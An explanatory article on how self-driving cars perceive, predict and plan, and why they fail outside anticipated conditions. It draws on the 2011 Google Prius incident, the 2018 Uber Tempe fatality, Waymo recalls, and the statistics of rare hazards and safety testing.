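# Why self-driving cars fail on unmapped roads and when their sensors are degraded

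## How does a self-driving car work out where it is and what is around it?

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using measurements from sensors on the car. Some, such as Teslas running the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, need a human in the driver's seat to watch the road. Others, such as Waymo's robotaxis, carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and by August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

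Both products depend on perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into an estimate of the road and the objects on it. Waymo's *Safety Report* (2020) describes driving as four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Software traditionally works through them in roughly that order, in a series of steps called a pipeline, which it repeats many times a second.

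### Joining a freeway

Merging onto a freeway from a ramp uses every step of the pipeline. Suppose a car is on the ramp at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Traffic in the nearest freeway lane is moving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a van in that lane is 80 metres behind the car. The ramp ends in a few hundred metres, so the car must merge either ahead of the van or behind it.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings, using cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction. Software can use that to read a road sign or detect a brake light, but a single image does not directly measure distance. Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. A pulse that hits a van 80 metres away returns in about half a millionth of a second. Many such returns together form a three-dimensional picture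 called a point cloud. Radar sends out radio waves and gives a coarser picture, but the change in the echo's frequency also shows how fast an object such as the van is approaching or receding, which the car needs when merging.

Waymo's sixth-generation hardware has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). It also has microphones, which can often detect a siren and its direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo, 2026). Tesla relies on cameras alone. Bad weather degrades cameras, lidar and radar to different degrees.

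The car next works out its exact position and heading, a step called localisation. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres, enough to put the car in the wrong lane, and Waymo notes that the signal can lose strength. Waymo's cars instead match live sensor data to an HD map, which is made in advance and records lanes, signs, signals and road surfaces to within centimetres or decimetres. On the ramp, such a map shows where the merging lane ends even while a truck blocks the view of that point.

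The software then has to find the objects (detection) and sort them into kinds such as van, motorcycle or traffic cone (classification). Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, helps with both. Waymo's software matches lidar distances to the corresponding pixels in the camera images to locate each object in three dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. *Driverlessed Chapter 7*, from Motional, another robotaxi developer, describes further algorithms that place the objects in a 3D model of the lanes, traffic lights and speed bumps around the car.

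A single snapshot shows where the van is but reveals little about where it is heading. Tracking links the van from one snapshot to the next, which gives a steadier estimate of its speed and direction. It also keeps a record of objects that have gone out of view. In a freeway example from Waymo (2021), a passenger car overtakes a slow truck and disappears behind it, and the software accounts for the possibility that the car is still there before attempting to change lanes.

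Prediction extends those tracks into the future. The van may hold its speed, slow down to leave a gap, or move over a lane, and the software estimates how likely each is from the van's movement so far. Planning then selects a path and a speed. If the merging car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it matches the traffic's speed after five seconds. In that time the car covers 125 metres and the van covers 150, so the gap shrinks from 80 metres to 55, a little under two seconds of travel, which is reasonable for a merge. Control, the last step, turns the plan into movements of the steering, accelerator and brakes.

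Suppose the van was actually doing 35 metres per second but the tracker estimated 30. After the same five seconds, the van is 30 metres behind and still closing at 5 metres per second. Planning and control worked as intended on the numbers they received. An error early in the pipeline carries through to the later stages, and it may only become visible as bad driving.

### Separate modules or one learned model

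In the design just described, which engineers call modular, each step is a separate piece of software whose output a person can inspect. Waymo worked this way in its early years, with separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and recognize that a light had turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the arrangement became unmaintainable as the system grew. Hand-built modules also lose information, because a programmer has to choose in advance which facts about a vehicle to pass along (its type, its speed, whether its turn signal is on), and later steps never receive the rest.

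The alternative is an end-to-end model, a neural network that learns from examples to turn raw sensor data directly into a driving path or steering commands. Tesla replaced its older code with such a model. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that the modular version had been much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve, a startup that also uses an end-to-end model, argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

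The two camps are closer than their publicity suggests. According to Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is structured. In end-to-end training, errors in the final output are used to correct the whole network, which can still have several distinct parts. Waymo's current system is trained this way. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes its parts: a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a slower one derived from Google's Gemini model that interprets unusual scenes (such as a vehicle on fire ahead), and a decoder that uses both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path. A separate layer of software on the car checks each path before the car follows it.

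There is still disagreement about how much of the process between sensing and steering engineers should be able to inspect. If a Waymo car cuts in front of a van, engineers can check whether the van was on the car's list of detected objects. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering keeps no such list, though it can be trained to produce one. Waymo's research model EMMA produced one alongside its driving path, but an object's appearance on the list doesn't prove that the object affected the steering.

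Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. This is Waymo's account of its own tests, and Axios adds that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favor Waymo because of its long head start. Faster progress in AI could still prove supporters of pure end-to-end systems right.

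### Who is driving

How much a perception failure matters depends on whether a human is watching for it. The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International that most people call J3016. It uses "dynamic driving task" for all the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, but not choosing the destination. Its six levels divide that work between human and machine.

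| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Restricted to set conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Human | Human | Yes |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human on standby | Yes |
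| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3 and above, what SAE calls an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task while it is switched on, with no human supervising from the seat. At Levels 1 and 2, the system does only part of the task. SAE uses "driver assistance" for Level 1 alone and "driver support" for Levels 1 and 2 together, but in ordinary speech "driver assistance" covers both. The ordinary sense is more useful because at both levels a human must watch the road and take over when needed.

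A car's automation level describes how the manufacturer intended to split the driving between the car and the driver, not how well the car drives. FSD Supervised can steer, brake and change speed, yet *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), a letter to Tesla from the US road-safety regulator, calls it a "partial automation system", a term for Level 2. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4.

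Cars from the same company can have different levels of automation, though. Tesla also runs a small Robotaxi service. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes some cars in the service driving unsupervised in limited areas, mostly on low-speed routes. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car in the service still has a safety driver. Tesla's latest target for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars is the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the Robotaxi zones.

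### The conditions a system is built for

The restriction in the table's last column is called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a system designed for fully access-controlled freeways in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. An ODD can also be a legal limit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved one for Waymo's driverless service on 21 November 2025, and Waymo attached the ODD statement and map to a filing with another state regulator.

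Passengers notice the limits on where self-driving cars can go. In 2023, when Waymo's cars in Phoenix still avoided freeways, a YouTuber raced one against a Tesla over a 21-mile trip. The Tesla took Interstate 10 and finished in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo took nearly 55 (Lee, 2025, *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*).

Some limits of an ODD are easy to draw on a map, but others change with conditions, as when lane lines fade or snow covers them. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 freeway system that needs visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch without any. It can continue briefly by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, but if the lines stay hidden, it must prompt the human to take over. According to SAE, all Level 3 and 4 systems monitor and enforce their own ODD limits. Level 1 and 2 systems don't have to, so the driver must judge whether conditions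 are suitable.

At Level 4 the system can't count on a human to take over, so when it cannot continue it must reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. This is the safest stable state the car can reach in the circumstances, which may not be very safe. A Level 4 car that suffers a fault on a freeway might leave the traffic lanes before it stops, or it might stop where it is. On the ramp, with a van approaching at 30 metres per second, stopping in the lane would be considerably more dangerous. Even a Level 5 car would sometimes need to stop and wait, for instance in a white-out snowstorm that no human could drive through either.

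### Brittleness, and three ways to fail

A driving system is brittle if it performs well in the conditions its makers expected but gets sharply worse outside them, often without warning. Other systems get worse gradually, so a little more fog makes them a little less accurate and the car has time to slow down. Testing for brittleness means measuring how performance changes as conditions become less familiar. One crash isn't enough evidence, because any driver crashes occasionally.

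Freeways show why this is hard to spot in advance. They are in many ways simpler than city streets, with few pedestrians and no four-way intersections, and Lee notes that Google's project could already drive on them in 2013 with an employee supervising. The public got driverless freeway rides only in November 2025, when Waymo announced them for the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). A supervisor can take over in the rare situations the software handles badly, but without one the software has to handle them alone. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway driving after several of its robotaxis drove into sections closed for construction, and it began to return in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

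When a car drives badly, the fault can lie in different places, and the remedy depends on where it lies. An example is the earlier merge, with a motorcycle close behind the van.

- The car did not see something. Spray hides the motorcycle from the cameras, no other sensor picks it up, and the software plans as if that piece of road were empty.
- The car saw it but misjudged what it would do. The van is on the object list with the right position and speed, but the software predicts that it will slow down to leave a gap, and it doesn't.
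- The car judged correctly but responded badly. The software predicts that the van will hold its speed, and the car still pulls out too late, or brakes to a halt at the end of the ramp when there was room to merge.

These stages are not always easy to separate. If the software detects the motorcycle but classifies it as a car, the error belongs to perception, though it may cause harm by leading to a wrong prediction. The outcome alone also doesn't show which stage failed. A robotaxi that enters a closed freeway lane may have missed the cones, which better sensors might prevent, or it may have detected them and planned a path between them anyway, which better sensors would not prevent.

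Driver assistance also relies on a human to take over when needed. NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 concerns nine crashes of Teslas using FSD in reduced visibility, which glare, fog or airborne dust can cause. The agency alleges a defect in Tesla's degradation detection, the software that checks whether the sensors are still working well enough for driving. The software may not have detected that the cameras' view had deteriorated, or warned the driver appropriately. Crash reports suggested to the agency that the drivers may not have known they needed to take over. The investigation was still open when NHTSA wrote the letter.

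## What happened when a Google test car left its approved routes in 2011?

In 2011 a self-driving Toyota Prius that Google was testing boxed in a Toyota Camry that was trying to join a freeway. The Camry spun into the median, and a Google executive riding in the Prius suffered a spinal injury. The public learned of this in October 2018, when the journalist Charles Duhigg described it in The New Yorker. Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* (2018) and The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) both quote his account at length.

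There is little evidence that this was a case of a car failing on an unmapped road, even though Google had put the route off limits.

### The drive

Anthony Levandowski ran hardware development for the project. While Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, was on paternity leave, Levandowski changed the cars' software so he could take them on "otherwise forbidden routes". Taylor found out, and a Google executive remembers a shouting match between the two men. Levandowski insisted Taylor would understand the need for the change only if they went for a ride. They set off in a Prius, both still furious. Levandowski was the safety driver, the person who sits at the wheel of a test car and takes over when the software fails.

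The Prius passed a freeway on-ramp just as the Camry was coming off it. Neither car made room, and they sped on side by side. The Camry's driver swerved onto the right shoulder and then veered left, apparently to avoid a guardrail. The Camry spun across the freeway, and Levandowski swerved hard to miss it. The swerve injured Taylor's spine so badly that he eventually needed several operations. The two cars do not seem to have touched, since Duhigg calls the event a "near-collision".

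Duhigg writes that a human driver could easily have slowed down to let the Camry in. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the two cars were level and the Camry held its speed while the Prius braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the Prius would be 16 metres further back after four seconds. Subtracting about 5 metres for the Camry's length leaves a gap of about 11 metres, which is tight at freeway speed but still growing.

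The Prius drove on. Levandowski and Taylor did not know how badly the Camry was damaged, and they did not go back to check on its driver. Neither they nor other Google executives asked the authorities about the accident, and nobody told the police that self-driving software had played a part. Levandowski emailed colleagues a video under the subject line "Prius vs. Camry". He kept his leadership role and, according to Duhigg, went on taking cars on unofficial routes.

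### What Google had to report, and what it said

California did not require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars until 2014. The Truth About Cars describes the 2014 rule as covering contact between a self-driving car and another vehicle. If so, Google might not have had to report the Camry incident even under that rule. Salon quotes broader wording, which covers a car in "any manner involved in a collision" that causes damage or injury. That could well include a car that forces another off the road.

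Google's public statements from those years are hard to reconcile with Duhigg's account. In August 2011, after a person driving one of its Priuses hit another Prius, the company said its fleet had covered more than 160,000 miles autonomously "without incident", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google self-driving car gets in accident* (2011). Google has never given the date of the Camry incident, so the incident may have happened after that statement.

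The later statements are harder to explain. In its first monthly accident report, Google (2015) said it was including every accident since the project began in 2009. It listed 12 minor accidents in more than 1.8 million miles and said the self-driving car had caused none of them. According to *Google releases more details on self-driving car accidents* (2015), the company also said in its summary that no injuries had been reported. A month later, a driver rear-ended one of Google's Lexus test cars, and the three people inside had minor whiplash. Digital Trends described this as the first time anyone had been hurt. If Duhigg is right, Taylor had been hurt about four years earlier, and much more seriously. Google may have left the Camry out because its own car hit nothing, though that is a guess.

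Former executives told Duhigg there had been more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. That total is close to Google's count, so the disagreement is mostly about how bad the accidents were.

No such figures exist for 2011, before reporting became compulsory, but Fortune (2016) gives Google's own figures for September 2014 to November 2015. In that period, technology failures caused the cars to signal their drivers to take over 272 times. Drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 25 metres. The failure rate fell from one every 785 miles at the end of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later.

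### How good is the evidence?

Most of Duhigg's story comes from unnamed sources. He attributes his account of the events on the freeway to "people with knowledge of events that day", but he places only two people in the Prius and does not say whether either was a source. Any other source must have heard about the events afterwards or watched the video. Duhigg does not give the Camry driver's account, which is why he qualifies the driver's reason for veering left with "apparently".

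The sources were also recalling events from seven years earlier, involving a man who had since fallen out with Google. Waymo had accused Levandowski of taking trade secrets to Uber, and Uber had agreed to pay $245 million to settle the case months before the article appeared. His former colleagues therefore had reason to remember him unkindly, though Google also had an interest in playing the incident down. No public investigation ever tested the account, and an outsider can hardly look for a police or highway record because Google refused to show Duhigg the video or tell him the exact date and place.

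The best evidence that the Camry crashed comes from Google, whose spokesperson called it "an unfortunate single-car accident" and blamed the other driver for not giving way. Google may be right about the traffic rules, because drivers joining a freeway are generally expected to give way. But the Prius did not make room for the Camry, as a competent driver would for someone merging badly.

Other outlets repeat the story but add no evidence, because they all draw on the one article. StationLM's *Search Engine Presents* (2026), a podcast transcript, gives some separate support for the background. In it, Alex Davies, who wrote a book about the race to build self-driving cars, describes Levandowski commuting daily in a test car over the Bay Bridge, which was "probably outside the bounds" the rest of the team had in mind. His account makes the claim about forbidden routes easier to believe, but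 it is not evidence about the Camry.

### Were the forbidden routes unmapped?

Duhigg calls the routes "forbidden" and "non-official", while Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case Really Was Terrible* calls them "off-limits" and "unapproved". Salon adds that the software was not trained to handle them, which looks like its own interpretation of Duhigg. None of them says that the roads were unmapped.

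Google's early test routes suggest what an approved route was like. According to StationLM, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, helped pick ten 100-mile routes in California, which included the Bay Area's bridges, Highway 1 and the hairpins of Lombard Street in San Francisco. The team had to complete each route without a human taking over, but could try as often as it liked. One person sat at the wheel while a second watched a display of what the software had detected and called out anything that did not match the road. They fixed the code after each drive. The team finished all ten routes by the fall of 2010. Completing each route once did not show that the software could do so every day, but it did mean that the software had already driven on fast, busy roads before 2011.

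Google also made maps in advance. Harris traces the practice to 2008 in *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car*. That year, Levandowski built a robot Prius called Pribot to deliver a pizza across the Bay Bridge for a television show. He first sent a lidar-equipped car to map the 25-minute route. Pribot had basic collision avoidance but could not predict what other road users would do, so the organizers had the route cleared and police escorted the car. It still scraped a wall on a tight exit ramp. One of its engineers recalled that "nobody thought to tell the robot how big it was". Google was still mapping the streets of Mountain View, its home town, in advance when Harris wrote, some years after the Camry incident.

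An unofficial route could therefore easily have been unmapped. But Google could also have mapped a road and kept its cars off it because the software had not yet been shown to work there. The Prius seems to have driven normally until it met the Camry, which fits either explanation, since it might have been able to follow visible lane lines without a map. No map made in advance could have shown the Camry on the ramp.

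A copy of Wikipedia's Waymo article at Knowledge (XXG) includes the criticism that a stoplight missing from the map would cause problems for Waymo's cars. The same critic wrote that lidar could not detect some potholes or recognize when a police officer was signalling the car to stop. These criticisms are too old to show much about Waymo's cars in 2026.

### What failed

Duhigg's explanation that Google's software "wasn't prepared for this scenario" suggests that the car detected the Camry but either misjudged what it would do or responded badly. The software may have predicted that the Camry would drop back, or it may have had no way to make room for a car that didn't.

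The account contains no evidence that the sensors missed the Camry, but it doesn't quite rule that out, because a Prius that hadn't detected the Camry would also have kept driving beside it. The Prius's log of detected objects, if it still exists, would show whether the sensors picked up the Camry.

Two other Google crashes are easier to classify. One was a failure of perception. One of the first test cars, nicknamed KITT, braked suddenly because it could not tell a yellow traffic light from a red one, and a pickup truck rear-ended it. Two Google employees later sought medical treatment, and the car never went back on the road.

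The other, in February 2016, was a failure of prediction. A Google Lexus in Mountain View was moving around some sandbags when it hit the side of a public bus. Claims Journal (2016) quotes the accident report, which says the test driver saw the bus in the mirror and "believed the bus would stop or slow". Google said its software had made the same prediction. The software must have detected the bus to predict that it would yield, so better sensors would not have helped. The crash happened near Google's headquarters, in a town whose streets Google had carefully mapped.

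### "An invaluable source of data"

Levandowski defended the incident as "an invaluable source of data" and a chance to learn how to avoid similar mistakes, according to Duhigg's reporting, which KQED's *Anthony Levandowski* quotes. He also told Duhigg that if your job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern", because it is always safer to leave the car in the driveway.

He had a point about real roads. Google's team first tested its cars in a concert venue's parking lot and on an empty runway, where they seemed to steer well enough. When Chris Urmson, who ran the project day to day, took one onto an expressway with a 45 mph limit, it weaved "like a drunken sailor". The car had been drifting a foot or two from side to side all along, but nobody had noticed on the wide runway.

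The argument is a much weaker defence of this particular drive. Urmson's team also went onto public roads to find faults, but with a second person watching the display and a routine for recording errors. Levandowski had just been shouting at his passenger, and Davies says Levandowski was "not necessarily logging data" on his private trips. The Camry's driver bore much of the risk without having agreed to it.

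### Outside prepared conditions

The case is weak evidence that the route caused the failure. On-ramps are common, and the Prius might have boxed in a Camry on a route it had completed before. Testing this would require data on how the same software handled awkward merges on approved roads, and nobody has published any.

The incident is mainly evidence about safeguards. Google limited its cars to approved routes to keep them out of situations it had not tested, but one engineer, Anthony Levandowski, was able to switch that protection off. The next safeguard was supposed to be the safety driver. Levandowski could have braked while the two cars were side by side, yet in Duhigg's account he acted only once the Camry was spinning. He may have been waiting for the software to handle the situation, since he had taken the ride to win an argument about it.

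He was still having trouble with merging in 2018, when his new company, Pronto, sent a Prius across the United States on its driver-assistance system. KQED found that early in the trip, the car ran out of merging lane behind a slow dump truck and braked from as much as 72 mph to 17 mph. Pronto kept the car in the left lane for much of the journey, which a spokesman said was to reduce the number of merges. The company was limiting the conditions its software had to handle, much as Google had done with its approved routes.

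Enforcing such a limit has its own dangers. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a passenger in Miami describes a Waymo that encountered construction and reached the edge of its geofence, the area where it is allowed to drive. The car braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp, where other cars swerved around it for 45 minutes until a tow truck removed it.

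## Why do these systems fail on situations their makers did not anticipate?

Unexpected things can happen even on approved routes like Google's. A sofa can fall from a truck on a street that a car has driven a thousand times. How the car responds depends on assumptions about the world. Engineers wrote some of them into the software, and the software learned others from data.

### A fixed list of objects

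Most perception software sorts whatever it detects into classes that its makers chose in advance, such as car, pedestrian and cyclist. A typical neural network computes a raw score for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the scores are z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, the probability of class 1 is

e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃ + …)

The probabilities for the classes always add up to 1, even when an object belongs to none of them. Suppose a loose horse scores 4 for cyclist, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for car. The formula gives "cyclist" a probability of 94%. That figure reflects only how far "cyclist" outscored the other two classes, because the system has no class for horses.

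*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of methods for spotting unfamiliar objects, reports that segmentation models, which label every part of an image, give wrong labels to objects missing from their training data. The review's examples of such objects include debris, animals and unfamiliar types of vehicle.

One remedy is to add a class for objects that don't fit any other. Lidar can measure the position and size of an object that the software can't classify, which is often enough for the car to steer around it if it stays still. If the object moves, the car also has to predict where it is going, and that prediction usually depends on the object's class.

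### Rules, and models of typical motion

Programmers write rules for some of a car's behaviour, and each rule covers the situations its author had in mind. Two sensible aims can also conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses, so a car that was yielding could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. The same conflict can arise whether engineers write the behaviour as a rule or train a network to produce it.

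Self-driving software also predicts what others will do by assuming that vehicles usually follow their lanes and pedestrians usually cross at crosswalks. It needs such assumptions because anyone standing at the kerb could step out, and a car that braked for all of them could make little progress on a busy street. The assumptions become dangerous when the software doesn't allow for exceptions, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

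### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Neither a missing map nor bad weather can explain the crash. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and lit by street lights, and the automated driving system reported no sensor failures. Uber had an HD map of the route, and its test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

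Uber's software had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that objects in the "other" class had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, though the software could project their motion forward if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

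Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and started again. This affected its prediction, and the car recorded the effect.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
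| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was travelling at 44 mph, about 20 metres per second, when its radar first detected the woman roughly 110 metres away. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved more than a metre sideways every second, which lidar can easily measure. But the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

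The car had time to stop before it reached the woman. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and let the braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking when it was about 2.1 seconds away from her at that speed. At that moment, the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride past in the next lane.

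Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the car didn't alert her. By the end of the delay, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Instead, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

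Perception, prediction and response all failed, but the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the agency concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided it or made it less severe. The agency also blamed Uber's safety culture. The system was still under development, and Uber expected it to make mistakes.

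Uber probably did anticipate jaywalkers, although its software had no provision for them. Its operators trained on a closed course where some motorized dummies played jaywalking pedestrians, and they told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Uber had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

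Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognized the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the changes fixed this failure, but simulating one known crash can't show how the software would handle another unusual situation.

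### The same pickup, twice

Software can also predict badly when its list of object classes includes the right one. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving along a centre turn lane, pulling a pickup that faced backwards. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

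Neither car had a passenger and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to the lasting mismatch between the directions of the two trucks, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's motion. Waymo does not say what path the software expected. A reasonable guess is that it expected the pickup to go where its wheels pointed, but the pickup went where the tow truck pulled it.

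Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one can't handle a situation, the others can't either. Two human drivers might both have hit that pickup, but probably not for exactly the same reason. A fix can likewise be applied to every car. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and finished by 12 January 2024. The recall it filed that February covered 444 vehicles.

Better prediction would not prevent every such failure, because a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes such a fault in Waymo cars. On faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping.

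### Confidence outside the training data

Learned models replace many hand-written assumptions with patterns from data, but this makes them vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Training adjusts a network until it gives high probabilities to the right answers on its training examples, but does little to control its output for inputs unlike any of them.

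A network that uses softmax can be wrong and confident at once. If the horse's scores doubled, to 8, 2 and 0, the probability of "cyclist" would rise from 94% to 99.7%. An unfamiliar object with one strongly cyclist-like feature can therefore get a higher probability of "cyclist" than a real cyclist half hidden behind a van. Software that slows the car only when confidence is low would not slow it for the horse.

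When a model has learned to drive by imitating people, a small steering error can also put the car somewhere the drivers in its training data seldom were, such as halfway over a lane line, where the model's next output is likely to be worse. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, calls systems trained by imitation brittle in rare, dangerous situations because the data contain few examples of them.

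One response is to train a separate detector for unfamiliar objects. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* describes a method that adds a small detection module and freezes the rest of the network, so that its handling of known classes doesn't change. For lidar, the review found little research and no dedicated benchmark, which has made progress harder to measure. *DriveOSS* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark that combines several kinds of sensor and contains 52 real driving scenes, including some recorded at night, in rain and in snow. Models train on scenes that contain only known classes and are then tested on scenes that also contain unknown objects. In October 2026, *DriveOSS* reported that unseen objects were still a major challenge for 3D perception.

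### The long tail

A company can fix each failure as it turns up, as Waymo did with the towed pickup, but there is a long tail of individually rare situations that together are common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard that a car can't handle, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. The car will then meet one every 10,000 miles on average. If engineers enable it to handle 100 of these kinds, the average distance between hazards it can't handle grows only to about 10,100 miles.

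Finding the hazards is slow too. Waymo's fleet, which has driven 200 million miles, would have met each kind twice on average. Because encounters happen by chance, the probability of never having met a given kind is e⁻², or 13.5%, so the fleet would not yet have met about 1,350 of the 10,000 kinds. Real hazards are not equally rare. The more common ones show up first, so early fixes achieve much more than this calculation suggests and later ones less.

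Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6.4 million miles of the company's driving logs for rare, challenging scenes, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture in the road. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 of the original distance. Many of these scenes were difficult but not especially dangerous, and different filters would give a different figure.

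The same arithmetic limits what test driving can prove. Suppose a car has a probability F of failing in any given mile. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a tester needs enough clean miles to push that probability down to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

Under the "rule of three", after n miles without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the full formula, which this rule approximates, to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5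 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. If the fleet's true death rate matched the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to assess the injury rate. These figures apply only if the test miles resemble the driving the car will do later and the software changes little during testing, but Waymo changed its software within days of the collision with the pickup.

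### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous because their design falls short, even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a working sensor and working software can misjudge a towed pickup. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware faults and programming errors.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups, by whether the makers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, makers should deal with known hazardous scenarios by fixing the system or restricting its use, for example by keeping the car off certain roads. They should also search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, test tracks and road driving. They aren't expected to find them all, but should continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably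 low.

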